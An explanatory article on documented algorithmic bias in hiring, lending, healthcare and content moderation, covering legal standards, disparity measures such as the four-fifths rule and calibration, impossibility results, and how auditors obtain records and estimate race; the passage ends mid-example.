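# Documented algorithmic bias in hiring, lending, healthcare and content moderation: how it is tested for and what has been found

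## The four decisions and what counts as bias in them

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats, scores or misjudges people of different groups that is not justified by their relevant characteristics. People have looked for it mainly in systems that help decide who gets something of value, such as a job, a loan, medical care or an audience online. The worry is about as old as business computing. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Joseph Weizenbaum, who worked on one of the first computer systems for the Bank of America in the 1950s, argued that computers would let large institutions strengthen their existing hierarchies.

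One of the earliest documented cases comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first sift of applicants. He studied how the selectors graded application forms and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings showed a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth, and it lowered the chances of women and of applicants from racial minorities whatever their academic record. According to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, up to 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview this way. The Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, published its finding of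 discrimination on 25 February 1988. A minister told Parliament four days later that the school had accepted the finding (*St. George's Medical School*, Hansard, 1988).

The case came to light through a matched-pair test, a method auditors still use to compare decisions on cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership. In 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found an administrator entering applications and asked to see one applicant scored twice. Entered as male and Caucasian, the applicant scored 19, which meant an interview. Entered as female and non-Caucasian, the same applicant scored 37, which meant rejection. Collier (2020) described the test from memory 34 years later in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*. The test showed that group membership affected the score, but a single pair cannot show how many people lost out.

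The school's intake would have suggested the opposite, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing. They also pointed out that the share among students is hard to interpret without the share among applicants, which nobody could work out because the form had no question about race.

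### What goes in, what comes out and who decides

Hiring systems take in a CV, the answers on an application form and usually the job description. Some also take test results or a recorded interview. The output is a score, a ranked list or a short verdict such as "recommend". Older tools match keywords or learn from past hires, while newer ones pass the CV to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to respond to written instructions. A recruiter then reads from the top of the list and may never open the files at the bottom, so a low rank can amount to a rejection without anyone reviewing the application. Before anyone applies, an advertising platform's software may also have chosen who saw the vacancy.

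A lender's model takes in the applicant's income, debts, requested amount and repayment history from a credit bureau. It returns a risk score, a number that predicts an outcome, here the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. The lender's rules use the score to approve or refuse the loan, and often to set the interest rate, so there are often two decisions to test. A loan officer may review cases near the approval cutoff or make exceptions, though lenders approve some loans with no person involved.

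In healthcare, hospitals and insurers use models to rank patients by expected need, based on diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and past bills. Staff then invite the highest-ranked patients into a programme of extra care, such as regular calls from a nurse. Patients don't apply for the programme, so those the model ranks too low never receive a refusal they could appeal. In organ allocation, a formula similarly ranks the people on a waiting list by medical urgency, time waited and fit with the donor, and a transplant team accepts or declines the organ on a patient's behalf.

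Content moderation systems judge posts instead of people. A platform's filters analyze text, images or video, sometimes with the account's history and complaints from other users, and estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. The software removes posts with high scores. The platform may demote posts with middling scores, so that fewer people see them, or send them to a human moderator. Over-removal means taking down posts that break no rule, which silences the people who wrote them. Under-removal means leaving up posts that do break a rule, which exposes the people they attack. A filter can harm the same group through both errors.

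A small example shows the parts that such systems have in common. A lender has records of 1,000 past loans, which are its training data. It uses them to build a model that predicts the target variable, which here is whether a borrower will default within two years. Of the 200 borrowers who had missed a credit card payment in the year before the loan, 40 defaulted. Of the other 800, 40 defaulted too. A model that uses only missed payments will give new applicants a score of 20% if they missed one in the past year and 5% if they didn't. The lender sets a threshold of 10% and lends to everyone who scores below it.

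That threshold depends on what the lender earns from a good loan and loses on a bad one, so it can't be determined from the records. With the same model and a 25% threshold, the lender would approve everyone. At 10%, if the future resembles the past, it refuses about 160 people who would have repaid for every 40 who would not. The records also omit everyone the lender turned away in earlier years, since those people never had a loan to repay.

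Bias can enter at each of these points. The target may be the wrong one. The St George's program learned to predict what the selectors would do rather than who would make a good doctor, and a health model may predict cost when doctors care about illness. The data may contain few members of a group, or describe them less accurately. A feature, which is a fact the model takes in, may be a proxy that stands in for another fact, as surname did for race in London and a postcode can elsewhere. The threshold may sit at a point where a small gap in scores between groups becomes a large gap in who gets through. The people who use the output may follow it for some applicants and overrule it for others.

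### Four claims that share a word

Someone who calls a system biased may mean that groups receive the favourable decision at different rates, that the system makes more mistakes about one group, that group membership itself changes the decision, or that people are harmed as a result. These claims need different evidence, and none implies another.

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and a tool that recommends whom to interview. In the first three versions of this example, the employer is only testing the tool, so it records the recommendations but interviews everyone. The employer therefore learns who could do the job, and the recommendations don't help or hurt any applicant. In the fourth version, the employer interviews only the people the tool recommends.

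| Version | Able to do the job (A / B) | Recommended (A / B) | Mistakes (A / B) | Does changing the group change the result? | Is anyone worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 0 / 0 | No | No |
| 2 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 20 | No | No |
| 3 | 50 / 50 | 55 / 55 | 5 / 5 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 50 / 50 | 45 / 45 | 5 / 5 | No | Yes, chiefly in B |

In version 1, the job is driving a van. Sixty people in A and 40 in B have a licence, and the tool recommends exactly those people. In version 2, the tool misreads the grading scale of a college that only B applicants attended. It fails to recommend ten people who can do the job and recommends ten who can't. These mistakes cancel out, so the totals look equal.

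In version 3, there are two branches, and half of each group applies to each. The tool gives A applicants extra points at one branch and B applicants extra points at the other, which lifts five unsuitable people in each group above the cutoff. The totals match again, but any of those ten applicants would be rejected if they were labeled as a member of the other group. In version 4, the tool rejects five able people in each group. The five in A find similar work within a month, while the five in B are out of work for a year because there is no other employer where they live.

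An auditor who looked only at recommendation rates would flag version 1 and pass the rest. An auditor who resubmitted applications with the group changed would flag only version 3. Whether version 1 should be called bias depends on whether a licence is relevant to the job. For a van driver it plainly is, and the gap is a disparity, meaning a measured difference in outcomes whatever its cause. If the employer required a licence for a desk job, the same gap of 60 to 40 would be much harder to defend.

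### What the law forbids

US law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment, the third claim, is deciding about someone on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact, which starts from the first claim, is a neutral rule that falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. In credit, the official commentary long held that a practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. In hiring, US guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a reason to look closer if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A model that never receives an applicant's race is hard to challenge as disparate treatment, so disparate impact has been the more natural ground for challenging algorithms.

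The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and extended it to housing in 2015. In Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He argues that such liability presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ and so pushes employers towards racial balancing. That understates the defence of business need, though employers do have to prepare that defence and may find it cheaper to adjust whom they hire.

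The executive order of 23 April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, including those in Title VII. It also told the Attorney General to start removing such rules from the regulations under Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money, including most hospitals. But an executive order cannot amend a statute, and job applicants can still bring disparate-impact suits under Title VII themselves.

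The change went further in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, removed disparate impact from the regulation with effect from 21 July. A neutral criterion now breaches the rules only if it works as a proxy that someone designed or applied to intentionally favour or disadvantage a group. The bureau also deleted a note that neutral factors in credit scoring could be challenged for their effects, and replaced it with commentary that describes scoring systems as generally treating "all applicants objectively".

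The legal dispute is about the wording of the credit Act. The CFPB relied on the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision, in which the Court looked for statutory language about the consequences of actions. The bureau found no such language in the credit Act. Its opponents answer that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that a 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide to applying it. The bureau acknowledged the report but gave the text more weight. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the point, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Two lawsuits ask federal judges to set the rule aside. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October 2026. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that represents them, announced the suit in *Trump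 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* sets out for lawyers the other routes that remain open. Disparate-impact claims over mortgages can still go forward under the Fair Housing Act, although the housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, borrowers have to rely on state law, so for now a lender may be liable for the effects of its car-loan model only in some states. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland added discriminatory effect to its housing law in May 2026. Under the president's order, however, the Attorney General is to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules.

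The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness. Providers' duties include examining their training data for possible bias and designing the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring and credit tools (the law firm Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*), and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

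The EU's older bans on direct and indirect discrimination at work remain in force during the delay, and they correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact. Ordinary content moderation is not on the high-risk list and falls under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. The amendment also makes part of an auditor's work easier. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it widens the permission to process sensitive personal data, including ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias.

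## Choosing a measure of disparity

An auditor can calculate the common measures of disparity from four facts about each person: their group, their score, the decision and what happened afterwards. The simplest measures need only the group and the decision. The example below includes all four, so it can be used to calculate each measure.

A health insurer scores 2,000 patients on their chance of an emergency hospital stay in the next year. It plans to offer extra care to everyone with a score of 0.8, but first it watches for a year without offering any, so the care can't affect the results. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. In A, 500 patients score 0.8 and 500 score 0.2. In B, 200 score 0.8 and 800 score 0.2. In both groups, 80% of the patients with the high score and 20% of those with the low score need an emergency stay. The insurer would therefore have offered extra care to 400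 of the 500 patients in A who needed an emergency stay, but to only 160 of the 320 in B.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | people flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Impact ratio | the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate | 1 | 20/50 = 0.4 |
| False positive rate | people flagged who had no emergency stay ÷ everyone who had none | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 5.9% |
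| False negative rate | people not flagged who had an emergency stay ÷ everyone who had one | 100/500 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |
| Calibration | share who had an emergency stay, at each score | 80% at 0.8, 20% at 0.2 | 80% at 0.8, 20% at 0.2 |

### What each measure is for

The selection rate and the impact ratio show whether one group receives a favorable outcome less often than another. They require only decisions and group labels, so they are the usual measures in hiring, where employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Lenders calculate the same ratio for approvals and interest rates and call it the adverse impact ratio. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes this ratio as the most common way to assess the fairness of algorithmic lending, but says it proves little because a low approval rate may simply reflect lower creditworthiness.

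The impact ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 90% of one group and 75% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.83, which looks mild. But the lender refuses 10% of the first group and 25% of the second, so it refuses the second group two and a half times as often. Auditors who report only the approval ratio leave that out, so it is safer to give the rates too.

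False positive and false negative rates measure whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Which rate matters more depends on what a flag leads to. In the care programme, the serious mistake is to miss someone who needs help, and the insurer misses half of such patients in B and a fifth in A. Suppose instead that the same numbers came from a lender, that the score was the chance of default, and that the lender refused everyone who scored 0.8. It would turn away 20% of the reliable borrowers in A and 5.9% of those in B, so the borrowers in A would have the grievance.

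In content moderation, the false positive rate measures over-removal and the false negative rate measures under-removal. Researchers can calculate both if people have labelled the posts. Error rates are much harder to calculate in lending and hiring, because they require the true outcome for every applicant, including those the system rejected.

Calibration answers the complaint that the same score means different things for different people. In symbols, a score is calibrated across the two groups if, for every score s,

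P(outcome | score = s, group A) = P(outcome | score = s, group B).

An auditor checks calibration by sorting people into bands of similar scores and comparing how often the outcome occurred in each group within a band. The auditor needs the scores, the outcomes and the group labels. The check suits lending and healthcare, where staff or software act on a predicted risk. A lender can run it only on the loans it made.

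Predictive parity, which is closely related to calibration, compares the positive predictive value (PPV) across groups. PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and here it is 80% in both groups. Calibration guarantees predictive parity when there are only two possible scores, but not when there are many, because the flagged members of one group may score further above the threshold than those of the other.

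### The four-fifths rule and its significance test

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US guidelines on how employers select staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a disparity that an employer may have to justify. A ratio of 0.8 or higher may still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant both statistically and practically, or if the employer's actions discouraged a group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

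The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law on job discrimination, discussed how to assess adverse impact in hiring tools that use AI in *Title VII and AI* (2023). On 8 December 2026 it voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), from SHRM, the main American association of personnel managers, also reports the final rule. Employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII itself, so they still need some way to tell a worrying gap from a trivial one. Published audits of hiring tools also rely heavily on the rule's 0.8 threshold, so readers need to know it to understand them.

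The usual companion to the rule is a pooled two-sample z-test, which measures whether a gap is larger than luck would easily produce. Call the two selection rates s₁ and s₂ and the numbers of applicants n₁ and n₂. The pooled rate p is the share selected when both groups are put together. Then

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ].

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between two groups with the same odds. If the odds are the same, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in 20. The office that polices federal contractors has used a similar threshold of two standard deviations, and z-tests were the main measure in the vast majority of its settlements, according to DCI Consulting. In the insurer's case, the pooled rate is 35% and z is about 14, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

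With other numbers, the ratio and the test often disagree:

| Applicants in each group | Selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 50 and 38 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 100 and 76 | 0.76 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 and 4,700 | 0.94 | 4.2 |

With ten applicants in each group, one more success would raise the ratio from 0.60 to 0.80. With 100 in each group, the ratio is below the 0.80 threshold but the gap could be due to chance. With 200, the difference between the same two rates is statistically significant. As the last row shows, with enough applicants almost any gap becomes significant, even a small one. An auditor therefore needs both the ratio and the significance test. For very small groups the z-test is unreliable, and an exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, is better.

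The impact ratio alone is unreliable for small samples. If a tool gives every applicant the same 50% chance of selection, and 20 people from each of two groups apply, the ratio will fall below 0.8 against one group or the other about 46% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early statistical study, found that the rule often flags even-handed practices and misses many discriminatory ones. Adding more groups makes false alarms more likely, because the auditor compares each group with the one that had the highest selection rate, and that rate may be partly due to luck.

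### Many tests at once

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in about one in 20 fair cases, so someone who tests 100 fair job openings should expect about five significant gaps. Reporting the worst of them as a finding would be a mistake, and an easy one to make when a vendor's records cover hundreds of employers.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this by setting stricter thresholds when there are many tests. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups faced the same odds. The auditor lists the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten tests, the threshold is 0.005 (5% divided by ten) for the smallest, 0.010 for the next, and so on up to 0.050 for the largest. The auditor finds the last p-value on the list that is at or below its threshold, and counts that result and all those before it as findings.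 Under fairly mild assumptions, no more than 5% of the findings will be false alarms on average.

Suppose an auditor runs ten tests. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor would report five disparities. With the correction, only the first three p-values meet their thresholds, so the auditor reports three.

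The correction can make a large difference on real data. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied the recommendations of pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played short online games. They tested each position separately, since pooling jobs into one ratio can mask the gaps within them, and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the absolute value of z was at least 1.96. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of the positions they could test before the correction, and in 10.6% after it. For Hispanic applicants the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, or from 46 positions to about six.

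Most of the apparent disparities for Black applicants remained after correction for multiple testing, but most of those for Hispanic applicants did not. The 40 or so positions that dropped out may still have real disparities, because a stricter threshold also misses more of them. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in enforcement, since a regulator can choose which employers to investigate. The number of other employers tested would also matter little to someone who applied for one of those positions.

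### Why the measures conflict

The insurer's scores are calibrated, but their error rates differ widely. Better programming can't fully fix this, as researchers proved in three separate papers after a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Critics of COMPAS pointed to its unequal error rates, while defenders pointed to its calibration.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considered systems that flag everyone above a threshold. The argument needs one more quantity, the base rate p, which is the share of a group that has the outcome. (This is a different p from the one in the z-test.) In the example it is 50% in A and 32% in B. Correct flags make up a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. False flags make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. But the PPV already fixes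 the ratio of false flags to correct ones, so

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it gives 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5.9%. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ because the first term differs. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues reached the same result independently in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017). The exception is a flag that is never wrong, because then neither group has any false positives and the false negative rates can match too.

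Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, with no threshold. Their version of calibration is a little stricter. Among people in each group with a score of 0.8, for example, 80% must have the outcome. Instead of equal error rates, they require balance, which means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't. In the example, patients who needed an emergency stay had an average score of 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B. For those who didn't, the averages were 0.32 and 0.24.

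The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, which is 500 in A and 320 in B. Now suppose balance holds too, and let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average of people with it. Then

500x + 500y = 500 for group A, and 680x + 320y = 320 for group B.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who will have an emergency stay must get a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, so the insurer would have to predict perfectly.

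The other exception is equal base rates. The two equations are then equivalent, and many values of x and y satisfy them. Even giving everyone the same score would meet all the conditions, though it would be useless for choosing patients. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. They assume nothing about how the scores are produced, so the result applies to a panel of doctors as well as to a computer model.

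An auditor or designer can still equalize error rates by giving up calibration, an approach that Kleinberg and colleagues credit to Hardt and colleagues. In the example, the insurer could draw lots to flag about 338 of the 500 high scorers in A, and could flag all 200 high scorers in B plus about 65 low scorers drawn by lot. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 13.5% and a false negative rate of 45.9%. But the insurer would leave out about 162 patients in A with an 80% risk while helping about 65 in B with a 20% risk, and it would reach about 443 of the patients who needed help instead of 560.

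### How serious the conflict is

Some people think calibration is the right test and involves no trade-off, because unequal error rates are not by themselves a sign of unfairness. The insurer treats any two patients with the same score alike. It misses so many patients in B because half of B's emergency stays come from the many people who score 0.2, and it cannot tell from the score which of them will have one. Coots and colleagues describe the same difficulty with comparing default rates, which depend on how risk is spread within each group and so can differ even when a lender applies one accurate standard to everyone.

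Another reply is that although the theorems rule out exact equality, a regulator might accept a small gap. If B's base rate were 48% instead of 32%, with the same two scores, its false positive rate would be 17.9% and its false negative rate 22.2%, compared with 20% for both in A. Many decisions also don't need all the conditions in the theorems. If a false positive does little harm, as when a nurse makes an unnecessary phone call, an auditor may care only that flags are equally reliable in both groups and that the system misses the same share of sick people in each. Chouldechova's equation allows both, although a particular score may not be good enough to achieve them.

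These replies work best when the base rates are close or one kind of error is nearly harmless. The argument from equal treatment is weaker than it looks because it takes the score as given. Suppose the insurer discards everything it knows about individual patients in B and gives each of them the group's average score of 0.32. The scores are still perfectly calibrated, since 32% of those patients will have an emergency stay. But nobody in B now reaches the threshold, so the insurer misses all 320 people who needed help. A lender could do the same on purpose by ignoring whatever distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones in a neighbourhood it wants to avoid. Both systems would pass a calibration check, although the insurer's failure would be obvious from its false negative rate. A calibration check also wouldn't show that a score predicts the wrong target, such as medical bills instead of illness.

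Error rates also affect what people pay. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives flagged people a heavier penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Among people without the outcome, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If a lender charged 15% interest to borrowers with a score of 0.8 and 10% to the rest, those in A who repaid would pay on average about 0.7 percentage points more than those in B who repaid. The lender could say that it priced every loan by an accurate estimate of risk, and the borrowers in A who repaid could answer that they were just as reliable as those in B.

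Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration clearly crucial but think it may still be important to know where balance fails, and they don't recommend how to settle a conflict between the two. This seems a sensible starting point for an audit. Calibration shows whether a score can be taken at face value, and error rates show who is harmed by its mistakes. If error rates differ between groups, auditors have reason to ask whether the base rates really differ and whether better information about one group would narrow the gap.

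| Question | Measure | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does one group get the favourable decision less often? | Selection rates and impact ratio, with a z-test | Decisions and groups |
| Whom does the system flag wrongly? | False positive rate | Decisions, groups and everyone's true outcome |
| Whom does the system miss? | False negative rate | Decisions, groups and everyone's true outcome |
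| Does a score mean the same in each group? | Calibration | Scores, groups and outcomes |
| Is a flag equally reliable in each group? | Positive predictive value | Decisions, groups and the outcomes of flagged people |
| Does group membership itself change the decision? | Difference in decisions within matched pairs | The ability to submit test cases |

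## Getting the records and finding out who belongs to which group

An auditor can calculate only the measures that the available records allow, and most of those records belong to the company under test. Auditors get the most data through an agreement with the company. The company can provide the inputs, scores and later outcomes of real people, which an auditor needs to measure calibration and error rates, but it decides what to share. The online lender that Coots and colleagues audited gave them every variable in its risk model but withheld the score, so they had to train a substitute model.

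Regulators and courts can compel disclosure, as Britain's Commission for Racial Equality could when it investigated St George's, but they have few people to do the work. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that a bill in Congress proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission to address the shortage. An applicant who sues can ask a judge to order disclosure, but Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* warns that proving a case would often require hiring data on many other candidates.

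Public registers let anyone repeat an analysis. US mortgage lenders have to report their applications, including the applicant's race, to the government, which publishes most of the details. *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), from the news site The Markup, uses more than 17 million of these records. But before releasing them, the government removes credit scores and the recommendations lenders receive from software provided by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage buyers. The reporters could therefore see lenders' final decisions, but not whether a racial gap in approvals began with the software or the lender.

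New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of these audits, because they knew of no central list and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The law lets vendors pool data from many employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, and some of the test scores came from a random number generator.

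Outsiders can also send test cases to a system and compare the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this the minimum access an auditor should have, because it gives direct evidence about the system, whatever its inner workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for more access, because with code, training data and the company's own test results, auditors can examine how the system was built and aim their tests better. The two positions are compatible, since test cases may be enough to show that a group signal changes a decision, but they seldom show why, and they don't show how many real applicants it affected.

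Outside testing can also be legally risky. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch, according to Raji and colleagues. European Union law now gives approved researchers a way to get some platform data.

The public learns about some systems only through leaks. Amazon found that its CV-screening tool was biased against women and eventually abandoned it without telling the public, who learned of it from a Reuters reporter a few years later. A leak can show what a company knew, but outsiders usually can't rerun the company's tests.

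Surveys and complaints reveal harm that companies don't record, such as months out of work, but few people know that software rejected them. Willingness to complain also varies. Raji and colleagues cite research in which residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets, so counting complaints could make a badly served group look satisfied. Complaints can still show where to look. In another study that Raji and colleagues cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections.

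### Who pays, and who can stop publication

The hiring company pymetrics paid for one of the best-documented audits of this kind. The company trained a separate model for each job, using the results of games played by an employer's best current staff. Before a model went live, pymetrics tested it on thousands of past players whose race and sex it knew, and it promised to release only models with an impact ratio of at least 0.8. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) examined the company's code and procedures to check whether it kept that promise.

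They read the code from seven finished projects, five of which pymetrics had picked at random, and confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They then tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated staff data, but failed. However, they found that nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing an untested model. The safeguard was a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which they considered reasonable.

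The contract gave the auditors some protection. Pymetrics paid their university, Northeastern, before seeing any findings, and did not know in advance which tests the auditors would run. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors made it public. It could comment on drafts, but the auditors had the final say. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson published the contract, the budget, a lightly redacted final report and the promise not to work for pymetrics's competitors that Wilson had to sign to see the code.

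The two sides had also agreed that the auditors would not question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. The auditors did not check whether the games predicted performance at work, and they did not review the company's yearly tests on real applicants.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, objected to the audit's funding, agreed limits and authorship. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, and the company later advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had gone against the company. Raji and colleagues agree that letting pymetrics help frame the questions compromised the audit's independence. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), by contrast, presents the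 audit as an example of accountability done well.

The right to publish unfavourable results answers part of this criticism. The audit's narrow scope is harder to defend. A model could pass the test on past players and still produce a gap among applicants for a particular job, as Bommasani and colleagues later found in some positions. Wilson and colleagues may have been right about the code, but an employer who read "independently audited" could easily have assumed that they had checked results for real applicants.

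Bommasani and colleagues had a different agreement with Pymetrics, which could ask them to remove confidential information during a 30-day review but could not veto their findings. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The researchers had to delete the data when the agreement expired, so nobody else can recheck their results from their copy.

An audit can cover only a small part of a company's system. HireVue, which sells video interviews and other assessments, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its work and announced that its predictions "work as advertised" on fairness. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that the consultants had looked at one test for early-career candidates and had not examined the code or the training data. HireVue's chief data scientist said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use and that the company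 had not limited ORCAA's access.

In a two-year randomized trial cited by Raji and colleagues, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firms did. Voluntary audits are also a skewed sample, because the companies that agree to an audit and to its publication are probably those that expect to pass. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told The Markup that she most often loses work because a company's lawyers fear finding a problem the company can't fix.

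### When nobody recorded the group

Even complete decision records are of limited use if they don't identify each person's group. Applicants may decline to give their race, and employers may not let a vendor ask for it. Pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but the data Bommasani and colleagues received lacked race for about 60% of applicants. In New York, 83% of the audits lacked race or sex for some applicants, and several lacked this information for most.

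Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing demographic data could change the impact ratios. For example, a tool might select 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, while another 50 applicants gave no race. If those other 50 were all Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 50 ÷ 150, or 33%, if the tool rejected them all, and 100 ÷ 150, or 67%, if it selected them all. With a rate of 50% in the most selected group, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33. By this method, 70% of the impact ratios in New York could have been below 0.8.

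That is close to a worst case, since the people whose race is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. But people who withhold their race may differ from those who give it, so the true share could be higher or lower.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

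US lenders are generally not allowed to ask applicants their race, except on mortgage applications, where they must record it. For other loans, auditors usually estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two sets of census figures.

Suppose that 40% of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. The applicant lives in a district that is home to 0.04% of all Black people in the country and 0.01% of all White people. The auditor multiplies each surname share by the matching district share:

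Black: 0.40 × 0.0004 = 0.00016

White: 0.60 × 0.0001 = 0.00006

The probability that the applicant is Black is the first product divided by the sum of the two, 0.00016 ÷ 0.00022, or about 73%. Real calculations include more groups but work the same way. They assume that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race.

If the two district shares were reversed, the estimate for the same applicant would fall to 14%. BISG therefore tends to miss Black people who live in mostly White areas, and they may also have higher incomes and better credit.

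The auditor can then give each person the most likely label, or split each person between groups, counting this applicant as 73% of a Black person and 27% of a White one. Either method can distort a disparity. For example, a northern district might have 1,000 loan applicants, 80% of them Black, and a southern district 1,000 applicants, 20% of them Black. The auditor knows only these percentages. One lender ignores race and approves 50% of applicants in the north and 70% in the south. Another ignores the district and approves 54% of Black applicants and 66% of White ones. The true gap between Black and White approval rates is 12 percentage points at both lenders.

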